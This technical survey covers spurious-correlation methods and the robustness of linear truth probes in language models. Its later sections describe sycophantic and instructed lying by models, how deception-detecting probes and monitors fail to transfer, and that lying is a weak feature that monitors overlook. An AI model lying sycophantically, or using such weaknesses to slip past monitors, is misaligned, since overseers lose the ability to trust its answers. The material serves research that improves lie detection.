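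For XRM, how easily a network learns each feature seems to matter more than how well the feature predicts. Pezeshki and colleagues tested four versions of Colored MNIST, expecting networks to learn colour faster than shape:

| Core feature | Core matches the label | Spurious matches, average in training | ERM | XRM with group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% |
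| Colour | 75% | 85% | 75% | 40% |
| Colour | 85% | 75% | 85% | 57% |

XRM helped whenever shape was the core feature, even when colour was the weaker predictor, and did harm whenever colour was the core feature. So a weak spurious feature can still dominate what the twins learn if it is simple enough. But XRM is unlikely to find S when there is no cue. Even the weakest spurious feature in these tests matched the label 75% of the time, whereas a network can learn nothing about the label from S alone, however simple S is.

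### Why pooled data cannot settle the question

Two of the datasets in this experiment have the same pooled distribution. Shape matches the label 75% of the time and colour 85%, whether shape is the core feature and colour the spurious one or the other way round. Lin and colleagues write out both versions with two-valued features X₁ and X₂:

| | Rate of X₁ in the two environments | Rate of X₂ in the two environments | Core feature |
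|---|---|---|---|
| First process | 75% and 75% | 80% and 90% | X₁ |
| Second process | 80% and 70% | 85% and 85% | X₂ |

When the environments are equally large, both processes give the same pooled data. Both features match the label in 63.75% of examples, only X₁ in 11.25%, only X₂ in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. An algorithm that receives only inputs and labels cannot tell the two processes apart, so it will fail in at least one. With the environment labels, IRM can choose correctly in both.

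Lin and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any pooled distribution that mixes several environments, another process produces the same distribution but has different core features, including at least one that was spurious in the original process. More data cannot help tell the two processes apart, because their distributions are identical.

The pooled table in the running example could also arise if C were the unstable feature and S were harmless. This would happen if C matched the label 90% of the time in one hospital and 60% in the other, and S were a coin toss in both. A method that works without environment labels must therefore rely on an assumption. EIIL relies on the reference model using the spurious feature, and XRM relies on the spurious feature being easy to learn. A developer has to judge from outside knowledge whether either assumption is plausible.

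### Using time, place or a second dataset

Developers without environment labels often have other information about each example, such as its date or location. ZIN, a method from Lin and colleagues, uses this side information, Z, to infer groups. It trains a function that uses only Z to divide examples into a few environments, two by default, so that separate classifiers for each environment would improve as much as possible on a shared one. At the same time, ZIN trains the main model to predict the label while keeping that possible improvement small.

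Two conditions make this work:

- Once the core features are known, no grouping based on Z gives further information about the label.
- For every spurious feature, some grouping based on Z changes how the feature relates to the label.

Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient to identify the core features, and also necessary, given some further assumptions. EIIL violates the first condition because it can assign each example to a group separately, using its label. In the running example without a cue, C and the inferred group together determine the label.

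Dates would help in the running example if A's records were mostly older than B's. ZIN could then approximately recover A and B, and would keep C. The second condition would fail if every day's data came equally from A and B. It would also fail for the cue rule, which has the same relation to the label in both environments.

The proofs don't strictly cover S, because they assume that each feature adds information about the label beyond any other. Lin and colleagues suggest removing features that don't. Removing S would work well, since it also disables the cue rule, but a developer can do this only if S is a separate input rather than a pattern that a network extracts from an image.

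In the simulation with two time periods, ZIN used only the time of each example and came within a percentage point of IRM with the true periods. The results on real data were also good:

- For recognising smiles in photographs where smiling correlated with gender, ERM had a worst-case accuracy of 48%. ZIN reached 67% with seven other attributes as side information, 63% with four and 48% with one. IRM with gender labels reached 75%.
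- For classifying land cover in Africa from satellite data collected elsewhere, ERM was right 58% of the time, EIIL 65% and ZIN 66% with location as side information. With climate data ZIN reached only 62%, which Lin and colleagues attribute to climate itself helping to predict land cover, in violation of the first condition.

One of the seven attributes in the smiling task was high cheekbones, which smiling itself probably affects. The conditions rule out such attributes, so the result may be partly due to luck.

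A second dataset can also serve as side information. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (Han and Zou, 2024) trains a classifier to guess the spurious feature. The classifier's score combines how much information its guesses give about the label in the training data with how much that relation changes in a comparison dataset with a different mix of groups. S scores zero on the first part. But if three quarters of a labelled comparison dataset came from A, S would match the label 70% of the time there and score 0.13 bits on the second part. C scores 0.19 bits on the first part and zero on the second. S therefore outscores C only if the developer gives the second part more than about 1.5 times the weight of the first.

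### Borrowing the groups of a related task

Related tasks often share spurious features. A background that misleads a classifier of cows and camels may also mislead one of sheep and antelopes. Bao, Chang and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features*, use a source task with labelled environments to find groups in a target task without them:

1. In the source task, train a classifier in each environment and divide the other environments by its mistakes, as in Predict then Interpolate.
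2. Train a representation that places two examples with the same label close together if the classifier was right on both, and further apart if it was right on only one. Bao and colleagues prove that examples with the same outcome have more similar unstable features on average.
3. In the target task, use this representation to cluster the examples with each label.
4. Train the target model with group DRO on the clusters.

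This can find S even though S is independent of the label in the target data. Suppose hospitals A and B have labelled data for another disease, and S relates to that disease as it does in the running example. A's classifier then follows S, and the representation learns to encode S from that classifier's mistakes in B. Clustering the 2,000 pooled examples by label and S gives four groups of 500. C has a 25% error rate in each group, so group DRO keeps it, while a model that follows S is always wrong in two of the groups. The cue rule still passes because its error rate is 10% in all four.

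Bao and colleagues tested 12 pairs of tasks involving digits, beer reviews, medical abstracts and birds. Average accuracy on the target task was 55% for ERM, 79% for their method, and 80% for group DRO given the true spurious feature. Sharing or fine-tuning the source model's features gave at most 56%. In a test on faces, the source task was to detect eyeglasses and the target task was to recognise blond hair. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over 38 other attributes, was 61% for ERM, 58% for EIIL and 85% for their method.

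These are large gains, but the source tasks were closely related to the targets. For example, one pair used odd digits as the source and even digits as the target. In the 12 pairs, the spurious feature's correlation with the target label ranged from 0.31 to 0.87, so zero correlation remains untested.

### Criteria for inferred groups

Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, propose two criteria that inferred groups must meet:

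- **Falsity exposure:** if some function of the spurious features has the same relation to the label in every group, it must carry no information about the label.
- **Label balance:** the labels must occur in the same proportions in every group.

EIIL can fail the first criterion when there are two spurious features. If the reference model relies on the stronger one, splitting the examples by the model's mistakes reverses that feature's relation to the label between the two groups, but leaves the weaker feature's relation the same in both. The final model can then use the weaker feature. EIIL also failed the second criterion on MNLI, where the ratio of one label to the other was 2.87 in one inferred group and 0.17 in the other.

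Chen and colleagues designed a method called SCILL to meet both criteria. It divides the data by the reference model's output and keeps dividing until the output no longer predicts the label within any group. It then weights the examples so that every group has the same label balance, and trains with an invariance penalty such as IRM's.

One test used digits with two spurious features, a colour and a patch. With settings chosen on data like the training data, ERM and EIIL were both right 51% of the time and SCILL 62%. With settings chosen on data like the test data, EIIL reached 64% and SCILL 67%. A model that used only shape could reach 75%. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words are a misleading guide to meaning, ERM and EIIL were both right 65% of the time and SCILL 69%.

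Group DRO can still reject the core feature when the groups meet both criteria, if the reference model uses that feature. In the running example without a cue, the groups that EIIL infers meet both criteria. Each group has equal numbers of the two labels, and S carries no information about the label. Yet group DRO rejects C when it uses these groups. Chen and colleagues assume that the groups depend only on the spurious features and the label, but here they depend on C.

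SCILL has the same problem. Without a cue, it groups the examples by C, and balancing the labels within each group makes C useless. It may fail even with a perfect cue. An ideal ERM model follows the cue rule but uses C to set its confidence, so its output takes four values, one for each combination of the rule's prediction and C. Splitting the examples by output until the output no longer predicts the label then removes the information in both the cue and C. The proof that SCILL works requires a reference model that uses only spurious features. Splitting by mistakes requires less of the reference model here, because C never changes the ideal model's decisions.

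### Results on Waterbirds

The most common test of group inference is Waterbirds, a dataset of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto photographs of land and water. The newest method tested on it is from *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026). Kumar blurs each training image enough to remove fine detail and checks whether a fully trained model changes its predicted class. He takes a change as a sign that the model memorised the image instead of applying a general rule. He then groups the images by class and by whether the prediction changed, and retrains, sampling equally from each group. The method needs no group labels and does not require choosing when to stop training early.

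The blur changed the prediction for about 70% of the birds on unusual backgrounds, compared with 7% of landbirds on land and 4% of waterbirds on water. Only 37% of the flagged images were birds on unusual backgrounds, because usual backgrounds are much more common. The table compares worst-group accuracy for three methods.

| Method | ERM | Inferred groups | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
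| XRM | 70.4% | 86.1% | 88.0% |
| Blurring | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |

The rows come from separate papers with different training procedures, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. Kumar reports a single training run on this one dataset. The EIIL figure relies on validation data with group labels. Without those labels, EIIL's worst-group accuracy falls to 64.5% in the comparison by Pezeshki and colleagues.

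Results also depend on whether the network has already been trained on other images. Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) reran several methods on Waterbirds in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*. EIIL reached 84% accuracy on the worst group with a pretrained network, but only 46% with one trained from scratch. Group DRO, using the true groups, fell from 86% to 51%. They consider Waterbirds too simple, and report that group inference works poorly on subtler spurious correlations.

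Results on Waterbirds also cannot show whether any of these methods would find a feature like S. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 184 on water, and 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land. The background therefore matches the label in 95% of images, with an odds ratio of about 359, so an ordinary correlation screen would easily detect it.

In the running example without a cue, a network has to memorise the images where C fails. If blurring flagged 70% of those images and 5% of the rest, sampling flagged and unflagged images equally would reduce the rate at which C matches the label from 75% to 54% and leave the rate for S at 50%.

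## A worked case: truth probes in language models

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on these activations to find out what information they contain. A *truth probe* predicts whether the statement the model has just read is true. Researchers hope to use truth probes to detect when a model outputs a falsehood even though its activations distinguish it from the truth.

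Most truth probes are *linear*. They multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results, and classify the statement as true if the total is above a threshold. The list of weights defines a direction in the space of activations. To train a probe, a researcher runs the language model on statements labelled true or false, records the activations of one layer at the final full stop, and fits the weights to predict the labels.

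*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives a reason for using the full stop. Marks and Tegmark showed LLaMA-2-13B a false statement and asked whether it was true, while replacing the model's activations at one position with those from a true statement. Replacing the activations at the end of the statement and at its punctuation changed the model's answer, which suggests that information about the whole statement collects there.

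### Affirmative and negated statements as environments

One of their datasets contains statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", with one true and one false statement for each city. Each country appears about as often in false statements as in true ones, so statements ending in "China", for example, are not mostly true. A second dataset adds "not" to every statement. The two datasets can serve as environments.

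The feature "true XOR negated" is 1 when a statement is either true or negated, but not both:

| Statement | True | Negated | True XOR negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The feature matches truth in every affirmative statement and in no negated one. If the two environments are the same size and half the statements in each are true, the feature matches truth 50% of the time overall and is independent of it. It is therefore an extreme version of S in the running example.

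It also has a simple meaning, since it is 1 whenever the city is in the named country. Marks and Tegmark call this kind of feature "close association". Truth matches this feature in affirmative statements and is its opposite in negated ones, so the correct rule here is the kind of environment-cue rule that fails in the running example.

A related feature is the probability a model assigns to the text. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the correlation between a statement's log probability and its truth was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. For statements about the meaning of Spanish words, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89. If the log probabilities vary equally in both environments, the correlations nearly cancel when the environments are combined, leaving 0.11 for cities and 0.03 for Spanish words.

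A probe trained on affirmative statements alone cannot distinguish truth from close association, because the two never differ in its training data.

### Marks's experiments with XOR

In January 2024, Samuel Marks tried to disprove a claim by Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind. Shah had suggested that language models often represent the XOR of two features in a form a linear probe can read, even when the model has no obvious use for it.

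A linear probe can't necessarily read the XOR of two features, even if each feature can be read linearly. If the two features are the axes of a graph, their four combinations form the corners of a square. A straight line can separate any one corner from the rest, which is enough to read "both features are present" or "at least one is present". But XOR puts opposite corners in the same class, and no straight line separates those two from the other two. A line can get at most three corners right, or 75% of examples if the corners are equally common. To do better, a linear probe needs another direction along which the activations vary with the XOR.

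Marks used 1,500 affirmative city statements and 1,500 negated ones. He put "Alice:" in front of half of the affirmative statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the others. The three features were the name, the negation and the truth of the statement. He trained linear probes on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest, using the 5,120 activations in layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B at the final full stop.

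The probes read the XORs with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in every case Marks tried, including "Alice XOR negated", which seems useless to the model. He also split the statements into affirmative and negated ones and subtracted each group's average activation from that group, so that a linear probe can't detect negation itself. The probes could still read the XOR of negation with the name and with truth. Marks concluded that Shah was right.

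To test whether any large network would give this result by chance, Marks shuffled the model's weights and ran the probes again, and he concluded that chance was not the explanation. It is less clear how general the finding is. Another researcher tried a similar test on a different model and got over 90% accuracy on each of the two features, but at most 75% on their XOR. A probe can reach 75% even if the model has no XOR direction.

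Marks also trained truth probes in one environment and tested them in another. A probe trained on the "Alice" statements worked well on the "Bob" statements, while one trained on affirmative statements transferred less well to negated ones.

### How a probe learns a mixture

Marks argued that if XORs have directions of their own, a probe trained where some feature is constant should learn a mixture of the right direction and an XOR direction. The argument is easiest to follow with a small model. Let T be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let N be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Their product TN is then 1 for close association and −1 otherwise. Suppose that

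activations = t·T·u + a·TN·v + n·N·w + noise

where u, v and w are directions at right angles to each other, each of length 1. The numbers t and a measure the *salience* of truth and of association, meaning how far the activations move when the feature changes.

In affirmative statements TN equals T, so the difference between the average true and the average false statement points along t·u + a·v. Using that direction as the probe gives a score, apart from noise, of

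- (t² + a²)T for affirmative statements
- (t² − a²)T for negated statements

The two contributions add in the training data but partly cancel in the new environment. If t = a, they cancel completely and the probe is right 50% of the time, as Marks derived. If association is more salient than truth, the probe is wrong more often than right.

The table gives the accuracies when the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The cosine measures how closely the direction of a probe trained only on affirmative statements matches that of a probe trained only on negated ones. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

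| Salience of truth, t | Salience of association, a | Trained on affirmative, tested on affirmative | Trained on affirmative, tested on negated | Trained and tested on both | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.24 | 0 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 99% | 91% | 98% | 0.6 |
| 1.58 | 1.58 | 99% | 50% | 94% | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 99% | 9% | 84% | −0.6 |

Accuracy on affirmative statements is the same in every row, so it gives no information about transfer. Training on both kinds of statement removes association from the probe, because association is independent of truth in the combined data. In the third row, the two separately trained probes are at right angles even though the activations contain a truth direction that works in both environments.

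### The exchange with Shah

Shah answered that the 50% result depends on the features being equally salient, which he did not expect. Basic features are more useful to a model than arbitrary combinations of them, so the model should represent the combinations more weakly. Marks's own plots supported this. Negated and affirmative statements separated along the direction in which the activations varied most, and "Alice" and "Bob" separated along the third most variable direction. The XOR of these two features appeared only from the sixth direction onwards. A weaker XOR would also explain why truth probes transferred so well from Alice to Bob.

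Shah also thought the problem was familiar. The XOR is correlated with truth in the training data, so a probe that uses it has learned an ordinary spurious correlation. He compared the probe to artificial agents trained in a simple game world where monsters were almost always present. The agents learned to collect shields and kept collecting them in worlds without monsters.

Marks accepted that one could describe it this way, but he thought the number of XORs made a practical difference. In the game, two basic features were correlated, a high score and collecting shields, and a designer could change the game so that shields no longer helped. XORs can mislead a probe even if no basic feature correlates with truth, and Marks saw no way to control for all of them by adding data.

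The XOR of truth with another feature matches truth in exactly the examples where that feature is absent. When the labels are balanced, keeping this XOR uncorrelated with truth therefore requires a developer to make the other feature present in half of the examples, even if it has nothing to do with truth. For the XOR of truth with two other features, those two must also have the same value half of the time. With 20 other features, there are about a million such conditions. Setting every feature by a coin flip would meet all of them on average. This is feasible for sentences built from templates but hardly for ordinary text, and it only works for features that the developer has thought of.

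Shah seems right that this is a spurious correlation in the usual sense, and Marks seems right that adding data cannot remove all such correlations, so whether they matter depends on salience. Marks thought he probably did not need to worry much about the XORs, but he was not certain.

Shah's argument is harder to apply to negation, because it isn't obvious which feature is basic. A model could first compute that Paris and France are associated and only then process "not". In that case truth would be the derived feature, and association should be more salient until the model has combined it with the negation.

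### The reversal in early layers

Later experiments are consistent with this. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured each probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

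Probes trained on affirmative city statements were almost perfect on other affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, their AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers, where the same kind of probe worked well on both affirmative and negated statements.

Poulis and colleagues then measured two directions that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had described in 2024. The general direction, like u in the model above, separates true from false in both affirmative and negated statements. The reversing direction, like v, flips its meaning in negated statements. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. If these shares stand for a² and t², the formula predicts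 reversed scores at layer 7 and scores near chance at layer 12. A researcher who examined only one layer could therefore conclude that the model has a general truth direction, that it has none, or that probes learn the opposite of truth.

Marks and Tegmark had seen the same sequence in plots of LLaMA-2-13B. The directions separating true from false in the two city datasets were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned. Alignment also appeared to depend on model size. For statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", the directions were opposite in LLaMA-2-13B and aligned in LLaMA-2-70B.

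Even when a probe can read a statement's truth from a model's activations, the model may not use that information in its answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant. Probes decoded truth almost perfectly in every model. But before post-training, several models answered poorly when asked whether negated statements were true, and post-training fixed this.

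### Training on both kinds of statement

The simplest remedy is to train the probe on both statements and their negations. Marks and Tegmark found that this raised average accuracy on their other datasets, mostly because the probes did better on negated statements about Spanish words. Training on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements also helped, even though most of the test statements had a very different form.

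They also tested whether the directions affect what the model does. They added the probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's answer moved towards the answer it gives for true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, a direction from affirmative city statements alone moved it 77% of the way, and one from affirmative and negated statements together moved it 85%. But for the number comparisons, adding the opposite statements reduced the effect from 71% to 26%. Mixing opposites seems to reliably improve a probe's predictions, but it doesn't reliably find the direction the model uses.

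*Whitening* requires less knowledge of the data. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions before the probe is fitted. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports substantial gains on several benchmarks without any labels for the spurious feature. In the model above, whitening would not help a probe trained only on affirmative statements, because truth and association always change together in those statements and whitening leaves their mixture unchanged.

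### Other tasks and other kinds of truth

Statements can differ in ways other than negation. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) used seven question-answering tasks as environments, including general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Its probes predicted whether the model's own answer was correct, which is a different label from whether a statement the model reads is true.

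Probes transferred between similar tasks, such as three collections of factual questions, but mostly failed elsewhere. The cosine similarity between probes from different tasks was usually below 0.5. Neither training on all the other tasks together nor using a more complex probe solved the problem.

Azizian and colleagues then tried to limit the harm by adjusting the threshold for accepting an answer as correct. They aimed to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers on a task that the probe had not seen:

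| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Correct answers accepted, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard adjustment | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Adjustment designed for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The strictest method met the target comfortably but rejected three quarters of the correct answers, because the probe ranked the answers badly and a cautious threshold cannot correct that.

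Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. The same probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying:

- In *sycophantic* lying, the model first answers a question without any context, then changes its answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert.
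- In *expectation-inverted* lying, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violates the user's expectation and counts as the lie.

The second kind changes the meaning of the label, so a designer who only wants to detect false statements may not mind if a probe fails that test. Sycophantic lying is more worrying because it resembles what assistants do in normal use. Post-training seems to make it harder to detect. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on it in the untuned 70B model, but 0.62 in the assistant version.

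When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the domains, it did about as well in each as the best specialised probe. A general direction therefore exists, even though the narrower probes did not recover it. This conflicts with the earlier failures less than it may seem, because Azizian and colleagues left the target task out of the training data, while the general probe was trained on every kind of lie it was tested on. Low cosines between probes are also weak evidence against a shared direction, as the third row of the salience table shows.

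Ying and colleagues found that a cosine that gives more weight to directions along which the test data vary explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. They still warn that a broadly trained probe may miss new kinds of deception.

Transfer between datasets remains an open problem, and *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) describes it as challenging. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) shows that activations often contain the information a probe needs to transfer. A probe limited to 8 to 15 well-chosen directions nearly matched one trained on the target data. But choosing those directions required labels from the target data, which a developer facing a new kind of lie would not have.

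### Which of two confounded features wins

In affirmative statements, truth and association are perfectly confounded, since no example separates them. An August 2026 study measured what classifiers learn in this situation. It used 37 binary text features, such as language, formality, capital letters, lying and sycophancy.

Each classifier was trained on passages where two features always went together, such as Spanish code in one class and English prose in the other. It was then tested on Spanish prose and English code to see which feature it followed. Suitable passages could be built for 663 pairs of features, and each pair can be combined in two ways, which gave 1,326 contests. The experiment compared linear probes on the small model Qwen3-1.7B with *fine-tuning*, which trains the whole model to give the label as its answer.

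A single strength score for each feature, like a chess rating, predicted the winner in 96.5% of pairs for probes and 92.4% for fine-tuning, even when the pair being predicted was left out of the data used to estimate the scores. Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. So if all the lies used to train a monitor share a conspicuous style, the monitor will probably learn to detect the style instead of the lies.

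For probes, a feature's strength depended mostly on how far it moved the average activations. This agrees with the formula for negated statements, where the outcome depends on the difference between the squared saliences. Making the weaker feature more intense hardly helped. Even when every sentence of a passage was a blatant lie, the probe usually kept following the other feature, and the winning feature changed in only one of 663 contests. Naming the intended feature in the prompt helped fine-tuning but not probes.

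Adding one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, was enough to classify the last combination correctly in 69% of cases. This approach failed systematically when one feature was much stronger than the other, and most of the failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying. Varying a suspect feature in only part of the data may therefore not be enough for the features developers most want to monitor.

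An automated research system ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed its code in detail. The authors think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, although they put the chance that the overall story is right at about 80%. Their main worry is the passages, which one AI model wrote and another checked. The ranking for probes was almost the same in four other models on a sample of 100 pairs, so it is probably not specific to Qwen3-1.7B. But any flaw in the passages would affect those tests too.

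### A checklist for judging a truth probe

1. **List what stayed constant in training.** If every training statement was affirmative, in English and about geography, then negation, language and topic are all untested. Build a test set for each one that could change in use.

2. **Report each environment separately.** The probe in the last row of the salience table is right 99% of the time on affirmative statements and 9% on negated ones, which average to an uninformative 54%. *Social Priors* (2026) provides a good model. It reports an AUROC of 1.0 within affirmative statements and 1.0 within negated ones.

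3. **Distinguish a reversed score from a score near chance.** An AUROC close to 0 means that the probe relies on something that changes direction. A score near 0.5 may mean that the activations lack the information, or that two directions cancel out. Training on both environments helps to tell these apart, because accuracy recovers in the second case.

4. **Hold out whole environments.** Random test examples from the training environments cannot show how the probe will do on a new task. Train on all environments but one, test on the last, and repeat for each. A good result after training on all of them shows only that a common direction exists.

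5. **Repeat the test across layers, prompts and versions of the model.** Poulis and colleagues found that asking the model whether a statement is correct changed the probe directions for simple facts almost completely. Probes trained without the question then failed at some layers.

6. **Find out how much the wording alone predicts.** Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing every probe with a classifier that sees only simple properties of the input. Applied to four influential studies, one of them on truth, this check showed that the text alone largely explained some of their claims. Do this in each environment, because a word that gives away the label in one may be useless in another.

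7. **Check the errors at the threshold that will be used.** On held-out statements in 15 models, the probe in *Social Priors* had a median AUROC of 0.96. At a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, its median detection rate was only 50%. Choose the threshold without using the held-out environment, then report both kinds of error there.
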